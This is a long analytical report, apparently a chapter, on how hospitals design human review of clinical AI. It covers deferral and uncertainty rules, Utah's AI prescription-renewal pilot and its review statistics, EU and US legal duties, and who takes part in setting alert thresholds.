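Suppose a review is counted as one-twentieth as bad as an error, so *k* = 0.05. On blurred scans, the model is right 70% of the time and radiologists 72%. The system leaves these scans to the model, because 0.72 − 0.05 is 0.67, which is less than 0.70. On scans of patients with metal implants, the model is right 90% of the time and radiologists 98%. The system sends these to a radiologist, because 0.98 − 0.05 is 0.93, which is more than 0.90. Radiologists therefore review the scans on which the model is more likely to be right, because they improve accuracy by 8 percentage points there and by only 2 on blurred scans.

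Unlike a simple uncertainty rule, this method considers whether the reviewer is likely to do better than the AI. But it depends on good records of clinicians' independent judgments, and those judgments may get better or worse once clinicians see only the deferred cases. It could also compound an old injustice by giving less human attention to patients who received poor care before. If doctors at a hospital have often missed heart attacks in women, *h* is low for women with chest pain, and the system will defer fewer of their cases.

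The simpler approach is to send a person every case in which the model is unsure. With a predictive score, this usually means every case in a review band, a middle range of probabilities. *AI-Instigated Human Oversight* (Roy, 2026) proposes a more elaborate version, in which the model would estimate its own uncertainty and further layers would check whether its answer fits the clinical context and whether it raises ethical concerns before the system escalates a case. Roy describes the architecture and its mathematics but has not yet tested it on patients.

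An uncertainty rule cannot catch errors in cases where the model is confident. Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases, with 98% confidence in 9,000 and 70% confidence in the other 1,000, and its accuracy in each group matches its confidence. It will make about 180 errors in the confident group and 300 in the uncertain group. If reviewers see only the uncertain cases, they can correct at most 300 of the 480 errors.

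That is the favourable case, because the stated confidence was accurate. A model's stated confidence can be much too high for patients unlike those in its training data. The pneumonia algorithm that had learned to recognise features of one hospital's surroundings might have reported equally high confidence elsewhere. A language model's statement of its own certainty is also generated text, and may be wrong for the same reason as the diagnosis. Repeating a question several times measures whether the model's answers are consistent, but they can be consistently wrong.

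A partial remedy is to review a random sample of the confident cases as well. In the example, a 10% sample would contain about 18 of the 180 errors, which could be enough to show that the model's confidence is misplaced.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah allows a company called Doctronic to renew prescriptions with AI, in a pilot that uses all five kinds of rule. A patient proves her identity online and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or its label. The software checks her prescription against Surescripts, a service with records of dispensed medicines, and asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in her health. It then recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

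The contract, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has signatures from October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. Its review schedule resembles the one the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes for a second company, Legion Health.

| Stage | Doctronic, as signed | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians review every renewal before the pharmacy receives it | First 250 patients | First 250 requests, with agreement above 98% |
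| Physicians review every renewal afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with agreement above 99% |
| Physicians review a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month |

Doctronic's contract named the agreement rates to track but gave no pass mark for them.

Fortune (2026) reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, but the signed contract required only 250 patients in total, as the commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) correctly stated. The state has since changed the terms. According to the Utah office, each medication group now moves to the second phase separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move.

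In August 2026 the pilot was still in its first phase, with physicians reviewing every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The initial term ran until October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision by the office. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the contract called for a review of every case.

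The first rule based on type of task is the drug list, which has about 190 common medicines and excludes controlled substances and injectables. In May 2026, the Utah office proposed extra rules for riskier drugs on the list. Before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, or of the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the software would ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. These patients would also have to see a physician at about day 90, whatever their answers. The AI would not be allowed to renew short courses of steroids by itself, and patients taking the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of their first refill.

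The last of these proposals shows how hard it is to sort drugs into safe and unsafe categories. The same memorandum describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it also proposes laboratory monitoring for a drug on the list.

A review trigger also cannot respond to information that the software lacks. For example, dispensing records do not show that a patient's kidneys have begun to fail. Critics therefore wanted Doctronic to have access to each patient's medical record, and the office acknowledged that such records matter most for long-term illness. But it recommended that the company encourage access without requiring it, partly because, by one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. A requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help.

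Patients can ask for a physician at any point without giving a reason, and pharmacists can send any AI renewal back to one. A pharmacist may spot a dangerous drug combination that the software missed. A patient is less likely to, because she may feel well while a drug is harming her. The right to ask for a physician helps patients who are worried or dislike dealing with software, but it is a poor way to find errors that patients don't notice.

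### What the first reviews found

During the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the remaining 9%. They considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

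A second physician then reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The second review could only raise this figure, because it covered only cases in which the first physician had disagreed with the AI. For a fair comparison, a second physician would also have checked some of the renewals that the first approved. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and relied on information that its AI had gathered, so they might not have known about a symptom that the AI failed to ask about. The state has begun an independent review.

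Even 97% agreement would fall short of Legion's requirement of more than 98%, though the two programmes may count agreement differently. Disagreement also does not necessarily mean error. Physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, according to slides that the State of Utah prepared for the licensing board. According to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status note from about three months in, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic's analysis had rated the disagreements no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk". However, outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities that reviews of ordinary patients might never have uncovered.

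### What 250 reviews without an error can establish

Suppose the physicians had reviewed 250 renewals and found no errors at all. The software might still make errors, since a small batch can miss a rare problem by luck. If the true error rate is *p*, and the cases are independent, the probability of finding no errors in *n* reviews is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes the probability equal to 5%:

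(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 250 error-free reviews, the limit is 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, the next 1,000 renewals would contain about 12 errors. Reducing the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 error-free reviews.

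Under Doctronic's original terms, the 250 patients had to cover about 190 drugs, so many drugs would have had one or two reviews, or none. Under the new terms, 250 reviews without an error in a medication group would give an upper limit of 1.2% on that group's error rate. But a group's average can still hide a dangerous drug. The contract's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban. If the review groups follow those classes, most of the 250 prescriptions could be for aspirin, which would leave little evidence about apixaban.

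If the reviewers find one error in 250, the limit rises to about 1.9%. Legion's first requirement allows up to four disagreements in 250 requests, so a system that only just passed could have a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%. The rule also holds only if reviewers notice every error. If they notice half and find none in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be 2.4%.

It is also doubtful that the reviewed cases are independent of one another. The original contract counted patients, but the new terms count prescriptions, and Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. Reviewers learn less from three prescriptions for one patient than from three for different patients, especially if all of that patient's prescriptions depend on the same mistaken medical history.

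The software may also change during the count. The other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after learning which escalations were overcautious. Reviews of the old version would then be weaker evidence about the new one, so a careful rule would require a new batch after any substantial change. Michelle Mello of Stanford raises a related concern in a commentary that TechTarget describes, which is that once an institution has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without facing the same scrutiny again.

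Sampling can find errors that appear later, but it finds common ones much faster than rare ones. Suppose the software issues 2,000 renewals a month and physicians check 10% of them. If 1% are wrong, there will be about 20 errors a month. The sample will contain two of them on average, and about one sample in eight will contain none. If 0.1% are wrong, about four samples in five will contain no errors. A hospital can improve its chances of catching serious errors by sampling more heavily from the drugs that would do the most harm. Utah's newer pilots, in which AI starts treatment, also return to full physician review after a severe adverse event.

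### Who set Utah's terms

Doctronic wrote the proposal that contained the review schedule. The directors of the AI office and of the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed the contract with the company's chief executive. Before launch, several Utah physicians and pharmacists vetted the drug list, and Doctronic removed the drugs they considered too risky.

The state's medical board had no such role. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, although the contract provided for sharing performance results with it. The board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that physicians were approving every renewal and that Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the second phase. The pilot continued, and the board could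 not stop it.

The state has since formed a working group with the board, and the state removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list after board members and others raised concerns. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state announced a network of outside evaluators in October 2026. New proposals now go through state officials, independent clinicians and the board's working group. Patients can decline to take part, ask for a physician, or send the office complaints and comments, but the office's published approval process gives them no role in deciding how many cases a physician must review.

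## What the law requires and what it leaves to the institution

Patients had no role in setting Utah's review schedule, and most laws on medical AI would not have given them one. Some laws require human oversight of the software. Fewer require a hospital to consult the people the software affects, and the strongest of these protect staff. Neither kind of law sets the score that triggers an alert or the number of minutes a nurse has to answer it, so the hospital decides both.

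### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility between the provider, usually the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital. The Act's oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that AI in a medical device is high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess the product. The vast majority of AI devices meet this condition, though some low-risk products that makers can certify themselves may not.

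Article 14 deals with the design of the system. The provider must make it possible for the people overseeing the system to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case
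- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The hospital must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

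These articles come close to defining human oversight as knowledge plus authority, but they set no minimum for either. Article 26 leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The Act requires two people to confirm a match from certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces, but it has no similar rule for mammograms or prescriptions.

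*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes how a clinic could provide oversight that exists mainly on paper. The clinic buys a sepsis tool that performs better than its doctors in research. It stops asking the doctors for full assessments, has them approve or flag the tool's suggestions, and gives each doctor more patients because approval is quick. Most of the doctors would probably end up accepting whatever the tool suggests.

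Such a clinic might satisfy Article 14, since its doctors could reject any suggestion. Article 26 is a better basis for a complaint, because doctors without time to think arguably lack the "necessary support" it requires. But the Act sets no minimum time per case, so a regulator would have to decide what was necessary. Giorgetti and colleagues also worry that the doctor would become a "liability sponge", absorbing blame for faults in the software or in a workflow that the hospital designed. The AI Act is a safety law and does not directly settle who must compensate an injured patient.

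### When the duties reach medical devices

The hospital duties in Article 26 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and set two dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
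| Uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as triage of emergency patients | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A deterioration alert that is high-risk because it is a medical device therefore comes under Articles 14 and 26 on 2 August 2028.

If the first unit of a model went on sale in the EU before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply to that model only after a significant change to its design. A private hospital could therefore install an unchanged older model in 2029 and still have no duties under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design is unchanged, so a public hospital's deadline may depend on whether it counts as a public authority.

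The rules for devices could also change before 2028. The Omnibus requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that providers need not meet the same requirement twice. The Commission may limit Article 14 in this way, but not Article 26. According to Taylor Wessing, a Commission proposal of December 2025 would also make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

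Hospitals that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The European Union weakened this duty in the Omnibus, under which an employer need not guarantee any individual's level of knowledge. A general training course could satisfy the duty without teaching a nurse how the alert on her own ward tends to fail.

### The clinician's signature and the patient's explanation

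Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data protection law, generally gives patients the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right has exceptions, with tighter limits for health data. When an exception applies, patients can usually ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Other articles entitle them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

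*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) points out that most clinical AI falls outside Article 22 because a clinician formally makes the decision, so the clinician's involvement, which is meant to protect patients, can weaken their claim to an explanation.

In Ankolekar's example, software marks a lung nodule on a scan and estimates an 87% probability of cancer. The radiologist sees the number and a heat map of the areas that influenced it, but she cannot tell from either why the software reached its conclusion. If the software alone had ordered a biopsy, the patient could invoke Article 22. Because the radiologist approves the biopsy, the hospital can reply that the decision was not solely automated, even if she did little more than accept the software's estimate.

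A doctor's purely formal approval should not defeat the patient's claim. EU data protection authorities say in their guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. By analogy, a risk score that doctors almost always follow might fall under Article 22. But the case was about lending, and a patient would probably need the hospital's records to show how little the doctor had contributed to the decision.

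A European patient whose score stayed below an alert threshold like Stanford's could argue that the software alone decided she needed no huddle. The hospital could answer that her nurses and doctors still saw her as usual, so the missing huddle did not have a significant effect. That answer is weaker if staff on the ward have come to rely on the alert to identify who is ill.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation only for decisions based on the uses listed in Annex III. Emergency triage is on that list, but most medical AI is high-risk because it is a device under Annex I. A patient on an ordinary ward would therefore probably have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of her deterioration score. Ankolekar presents the Act as a new legal basis for patients to seek explanations, which suggests a broader right than Article 86 provides.

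A hospital can give explanations anyway. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends, how confident it is in practical terms, where it is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are. The hospital could check whether patients can answer those questions after an appointment, which tests understanding better than a record that they were given a leaflet.

### The FDA's test of independent review

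US device law also considers the clinician's role, but it does so to decide whether the Food and Drug Administration regulates the software at all. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, decision support is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the FDA (2026) explains in its current guidance:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or signals and patterns from systems such as heart monitors.
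2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, list the data it needs, and explain in plain language how the developers built and tested it. The output should also show relevant facts about the individual patient. In one of the guidance's examples, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure identifies the medical guidelines it used, how the patient's details match them, and whether any expected information was missing from the patient's record. A doctor with time to read this information could reject a recommendation for a good reason.

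Software for urgent decisions fails this test because it leaves the clinician too little time. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, which can make clinicians follow bad advice or fail to act because no alert prompted them. A program that predicts future cardiovascular events from a few routine measurements can therefore avoid regulation, while one that predicts an event within the next 24 hours remains a device.

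The FDA's current guidance on clinical decision support software dates from 29 January 2026, weeks after the version it replaced. An earlier version, from 2022, drew criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). National Law Review reports that the agency removed most of the language under which time-critical software automatically failed the third criterion, but left it in at least one place. The agency also added urgency and the level of automation to its discussion of the fourth criterion. Developers of urgent alerts may therefore have gained little from the revision.

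The guidance lists deterioration alerts among its examples of devices. One such program analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to identify patients who are getting worse, and another detects sepsis and raises an alarm. Stanford's alert closely resembles them, but the guidance is not binding, and whether a product counts as a device depends on its intended use.

If an alert is a device, the FDA can set requirements for its maker, such as review before sale. If it is not, the maker avoids those requirements, partly on the assumption that clinicians can assess the recommendation for themselves. In either case, the independent-review test does not require a hospital to ensure that clinicians make that assessment.

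### Federal hospitals and voluntary guidance

No general federal law requires a private American hospital to have a person review every AI output, although malpractice law, anti-discrimination law and state rules can affect how it uses AI. Federal hospitals have more specific duties. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which binds federal agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs and its hospitals.

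The memorandum's main safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as rights, health or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI used for diagnosis or treatment is high-impact. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it provides that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so a hospital cannot avoid the safeguards just by adding a doctor's signature.

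Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI. These include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training for operators and suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision should have access to human review and an appeal where appropriate. Agencies must also seek feedback from end users and the public where appropriate, and use it in their decisions.

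M-25-21 replaced a 2024 memorandum and kept its requirements for oversight and feedback, but not its specific instruction to consult affected communities. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular use. The White House can replace the memorandum without a vote in Congress, so a veterans' hospital that relies on it needs to check that it is still in force.

Private hospitals have guidance from the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. In September 2025, they jointly published advice on seven subjects:

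- policies and governance
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- continued monitoring of quality
- confidential reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- staff training.

The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital does not lose its accreditation for ignoring it. The two organisations said that playbooks and a voluntary certification programme would follow. Because accreditation matters a great deal to hospitals, the guidance may still influence them more than similar advice from a university would. But each hospital still chooses its own thresholds and reviewers, and the guidance does not give patients a vote.

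### Duties to inform, consult or agree

The AI Act places heavier duties on hospitals to provide oversight than to consult anyone. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the workers who will be "subject to" a high-risk system before using it at the workplace. Employers do not have to change their plans if workers or their representatives object. It is also unclear which hospital workers are covered. A nurse whose performance the software rates is clearly subject to it, but a nurse who receives an alert about a patient may not be, so a cautious hospital would inform both.

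The GDPR gives patients a modest right to be heard. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before data processing likely to create a high risk, including large-scale use of health data. During the assessment, the hospital must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". In their guidelines, EU data protection authorities advise an organisation to record its reasons if it decides not to ask. A hospital that does ask is only consulting patients, because it still makes the decision itself.

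German works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a company, have more power. Their rights under the Works Constitution Act depend on the decision being made. An employer planning to introduce AI into working procedures must inform the council in good time and discuss the effects on employees with it. If the council has to assess AI, the law treats an outside expert as necessary, and the employer normally pays.

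The employer needs the council's consent for technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Act refers to equipment "designed" for monitoring, but German labour courts have long held that equipment only has to be capable of it. If the employer and council cannot agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board's decision replaces the missing agreement. This is shared decision-making in the sense used earlier.

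A works council's right of consent depends on whether the employer can use a technology to monitor employees, not on whether the technology is AI. In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their own accounts in a web browser. Their use of ChatGPT gave the council no right of consent because the company could not see what they did in those accounts.

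If a deterioration alert records who opened it and how long they took to respond, a works council could insist on limits to how managers use those records, such as a ban on ranking nurses by response time. The council would have a weaker claim to decide whether the alert threshold should be 65 or 60, because that is mainly a clinical question, though a lower threshold would give its members more work. Because its members are employees, the council represents patients' interests only when they coincide with those of employees.

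Many German hospitals also fall outside this law. Public hospitals have staff councils under separate legislation, and church-run hospitals have their own system of staff representation. In the United States, comparable power over new technology usually comes from a union contract.

### What the hospital must still decide about its alert

Suppose a private German hospital that is covered by the Works Constitution Act installs an alert like Stanford's in 2029. The alert is a high-risk medical device, and its model first went on sale after August 2028. Article 26 applies in full, and the works council shares control over any records of how staff respond. Stanford, as a private American hospital, has neither of these duties. Yet both hospitals would have to answer most of the same questions:

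| Question | What the law settles for the German hospital | What both hospitals must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases? | Use must follow the provider's instructions | The threshold, within any limits the provider sets, and whether anyone checks patients below it |
| Which reviewer? | Someone with competence, training and authority | Ward staff or a specialist team, and who covers nights |
| When? | No fixed time, though reviewers need support | The deadline for a response and how many patients each nurse has |
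| With what information? | The system must allow correct interpretation | Whether to add local error rates and known weaknesses |
| With what authority? | Reviewers must be able to override the output | Whether a nurse can call the rapid response team without a doctor's approval |
| Who helps set the rule? | The works council on staff monitoring, and patients' views where appropriate | Whether patients and frontline staff advise, vote or decide |

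The German hospital could take on the legal duties of a provider if it changed the system's intended purpose or substantially modified the system. Choosing a different threshold within the range the instructions allow should not have that effect.

Both hospitals must also decide who checks whether error rates differ between groups of patients. The Omnibus allows hospitals to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias, and sets strict conditions on security and deletion. But the European Union states that this permission does not oblige a hospital to look for bias. A German hospital could comply with this provision without comparing how often the alert misses patients from different ethnic groups, unless its own rule or another law requires the comparison.

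## Who takes part in setting the rules and with what power

When a hospital installs an alert for patient deterioration, it has to decide what threshold triggers the alert, who reviews it and how long they have to respond. No one person knows enough to make all of these decisions well, and the people who could help have different interests in the result.

| Group | What they know | What they have at stake |
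|---|---|---|
| Patients | How it feels to get worse while nobody notices, or to lose sleep to a needless check | Timely help, rest and privacy |
| Carers | How the patient normally looks, talks and behaves | Whether staff listen when they report a change |
| Nurses | Signs of illness at the bedside, and what work an alert interrupts | Patients' safety, workload, blame and jobs |
| Physicians | Which causes they can treat, and the risks of treatment | Time, clinical freedom and legal liability |
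| Safety officers | Patterns in incident reports from different wards | Fewer injuries, and records that satisfy inspectors |
| Data scientists | Error rates, gaps in the data and drift | The reputation of a tool they may have built or chosen |
| Managers | Staffing, budgets and competing demands | Costs and the hospital's reputation |
| Vendors | How they built and tested the tool, and which settings a hospital can change | Sales, and few requests for costly changes |

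Some of this knowledge never reaches the patient's record. *A.I.'s impact on nursing and health care*, a statement by National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, lists the smell of a patient's breath, skin tone and demeanour as signs that software often misses. Software can also detect things that nurses miss. In Hagland's (2026) interview, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise describes a heart rate that rises from 87 to 125 over six hours. A model can detect the trend before any single reading causes alarm.

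Goettl also warns against treating nurses as a single group. He wants to involve both nurses who specialise in informatics, who can explain how an alert moves through the electronic record, and triage nurses, who know what happens when an alert arrives while they are assessing another patient.

People with a stake in a rule can still be right about it. A nurse who asks for fewer alerts may want an easier shift, and she may also be right that staff will pay less attention to the fifth false alarm than to the first. Patients' interests can also conflict with each other, since a huddle for one patient takes a nurse away from another. A committee can weigh its members' claims better if they disclose what they stand to gain or lose.

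### Who takes part at present

In *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science*, Idnay, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed US institutions that receive federal funding to turn medical research into treatments. They invited the leaders of 64 sites and received 36 complete responses. Senior leaders took part in decisions about generative AI at 94.4% of the sites. Nurses, patients and community representatives took part significantly less often than senior and departmental leaders. Nurses were also less involved than researchers and IT staff.

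A committee with members from several departments led these decisions at 80.6% of the sites, though such a committee can include doctors, lawyers and programmers but no bedside nurse. At 61.1% of the sites, decisions came from the top down. Eight sites had no formal AI committee or were unsure whether they had one, and none of them involved patients or community representatives.

The survey covered governance of generative AI in general, including its use in research and in summarising records. It had no questions about who sets alert thresholds or decides which outputs a person reviews. Fifteen responses covered a research organisation but not its affiliated hospital, and all the responses came from senior leaders, who may not know about every discussion on the wards. The figures therefore show who had access to decisions about generative AI at these sites, but not how often nurses or patients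 help write intervention rules.

Even people who favour wide participation may not achieve it in every project. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation* (Schönfelder et al., 2026) proposes a framework for hospitals that build their own AI, in which employee representatives protect working conditions and quality managers monitor patient safety. One of its examples is a German tool that predicts falls, pressure ulcers and malnutrition. The paper lists managers, developers, IT specialists, clinical experts and users among those who helped develop the tool, but no employee representatives or quality managers.

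### The unclaimed decision

Jialin Liu and Siru Liu argue in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* that a hospital can follow every approval procedure without anyone clearly taking responsibility for justifying a consequential choice to the public. They call such a choice about a system's purpose, threshold, population or priorities an "unclaimed decision".

Such gaps can arise because each authority decides a different question. A regulator may decide whether a deterioration score is safe enough to sell, a hospital committee decides whether to install it, and a doctor decides how to treat a patient it flags. All three can do their jobs well without explaining to a patient who scores 64 why nobody held a huddle about her. Someone at Stanford chose 65 as the threshold for a huddle. That decision would be unclaimed only if no one accepted the duty to defend it to the people it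 affects.

A more basic gap is not knowing who may decide. Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, studied a hospital in Hebei Province, China, that introduced AI into three areas of care over 18 months. The hospital suspended the AI in one area until it had settled who had the authority to update it. Even after a hospital settles this, patients may not know why it chose a particular update, and no one may have taken responsibility for that choice.

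Asking each patient for consent would not solve this problem either. A patient may agree to let software monitor her, but she cannot consent for the man in the next bed, who waits longer for pain relief while the nurse they share attends a huddle about her. Liu and Liu therefore distinguish three forms of protection. Voice is influence over the rule, contestability is the ability to challenge a decision and have someone properly reconsider it, and exit is a practical way to avoid the AI. Exit is hard to offer on a ward where the software scores everyone, so voice and contestability matter more there.

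### Mapping the people an alert affects

To find out who should have a voice, Liu and Liu propose four steps. A hospital with an alert like Stanford's could apply them as follows:

1. Identify the people whose care, access, work or responsibilities may change. These include patients who reach the threshold, patients who do not, the nurses and physicians who hold huddles, and the rapid response team.
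2. Trace the indirect effects. Other patients may lose nursing time, carers may have to answer more questions, and some groups may have more missed cases than others. If a vendor trains a model on local records, the people in those records also have an interest in its use.
3. Look for people whom the usual invitations would miss. Some patients do not speak the hospital's main language, have dementia or live far away. Others are too ill to attend, and some have died, so bereaved relatives may be the only people who can describe a missed deterioration from the family's side.
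4. Publish the list, with reasons for including and excluding groups, how the hospital recruited people, and who is missing. Invite corrections, and revise the list after an important change, such as extending the alert to the maternity ward.

The mapping highlights patients below the threshold, who make up the large majority. They may not know that the software scored them, so they are unlikely to ask for a seat on a committee. Stanford's rule also excludes patients receiving comfort care only. This may be sensible because the steps that follow an alert could conflict with their wishes, but palliative care staff and families could check whether the exclusion works as intended.

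Liu and Liu describe their method as a heuristic and have not validated it as a way to choose a representative sample. The method also does not determine how much weight each group deserves. A hospital that listed everyone with an indirect interest could end up with dozens of groups and would still have to choose among them.

### Matching power to consequences

Liu and Liu want institutions to tell participants how much influence they will have before the work begins. They would increase that influence as a tool's effects become more serious:

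| Type of use | Power for affected parties |
|---|---|
| Low impact and easy to avoid | They give advice, and the institution replies with reasons |
| Consequential | Their representatives help set the conditions of use, monitoring priorities and review triggers |
| High impact, a threat to rights, or effectively unavoidable | They hold formally delegated power to require reconsideration or pause the tool |

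Where a tool belongs depends on how serious its clinical effects are, how widely it redistributes care or burdens, how hard its effects are to reverse, and whether people have a genuine choice about it. A deterioration alert would probably belong in the last row because it concerns patients who may die, covers many wards, and cannot easily be avoided by anyone on them. Although the hospital can change the alert's threshold in an afternoon, it cannot undo the harm from a missed deterioration.

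With the power in the last row, affected parties could make the hospital reconsider a threshold of 65, but they could not replace it with 60 unless the hospital had delegated that decision as well. They would hold this power collectively, so one patient could not switch off a service that others use. The hospital would remain responsible for the result, and a majority vote could not override safety duties or protections against discrimination.

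Pausing a tool can also do harm. If Stanford's alert prevents as many emergencies as Gallo and colleagues estimated, a panel that stopped it over a privacy concern could leave patients worse off while it deliberated. A hospital that gives a panel this power should state what will replace the alert during a pause, and let the panel restrict the tool instead of stopping it.

Schönfelder and colleagues do not think every group should take part in every decision or have an equal say. They warn that suggesting otherwise could disappoint people, reduce their trust and slow the work. It is more important for a patient representative to have a vote on which harms matter than on the format of the database. But if only managers and programmers assign these decisions, they can label a contested choice "technical" and keep it for themselves. The affected parties should therefore help determine which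 decisions they take part in.

### Written rules and the rules people follow

A committee may agree on a rule that staff do not follow. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied this difference through "rules in use", the dos and don'ts that people learn on the job and that may not be written down. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) applies her seven categories to oversight in hospitals in England and Wales. The examples in the last column below are invented to show how ward practice could depart from a written rule for a deterioration alert.

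| Kind of rule | What it settles | How practice could depart from the document |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Which roles exist | The document names each patient's nurse, but the senior nurse answers every alert |
| Boundary | Who may enter or leave a role | Only trained staff may respond, but temporary nurses do so without training |
| Choice | What each person may do | A nurse may call the rapid response team, but she always asks a doctor first |
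| Aggregation | How several people reach one decision | The nurse and doctor should agree, but the doctor decides |
| Information | Who knows what | Everyone should know the alert's weaknesses, but only the day shift hears about them |
| Payoff | What people gain or lose | The hospital supports cautious calls, but colleagues mock a nurse after a false alarm |
| Scope | Which outcomes are possible | Staff may request intensive care, but they do not ask when the unit is full |

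Rank can cause several of these departures at once. Morgan and colleagues point out that a junior doctor's progress depends partly on how senior colleagues assess her. If she thinks the consultant has misread an alert, she has a reason to keep quiet even though the policy encourages her to speak. They drew their analysis mainly from existing literature and did not measure how often this happens with AI. They also describe oversight as the work of a team whose members question and explain things to one another. A rule that names one reviewer may therefore omit the conversations through which staff catch mistakes.

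Ostrom's categories help in choosing participants, because a manager can read the policy but may need a night nurse to explain what happens overnight. They also apply to the committee. A patient representative may have a formal vote but little influence if the chair settles the agenda with the vendor beforehand. A nurse may have equal speaking time and still withhold criticism in front of the person who schedules her shifts.

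### What nurses have obtained by bargaining

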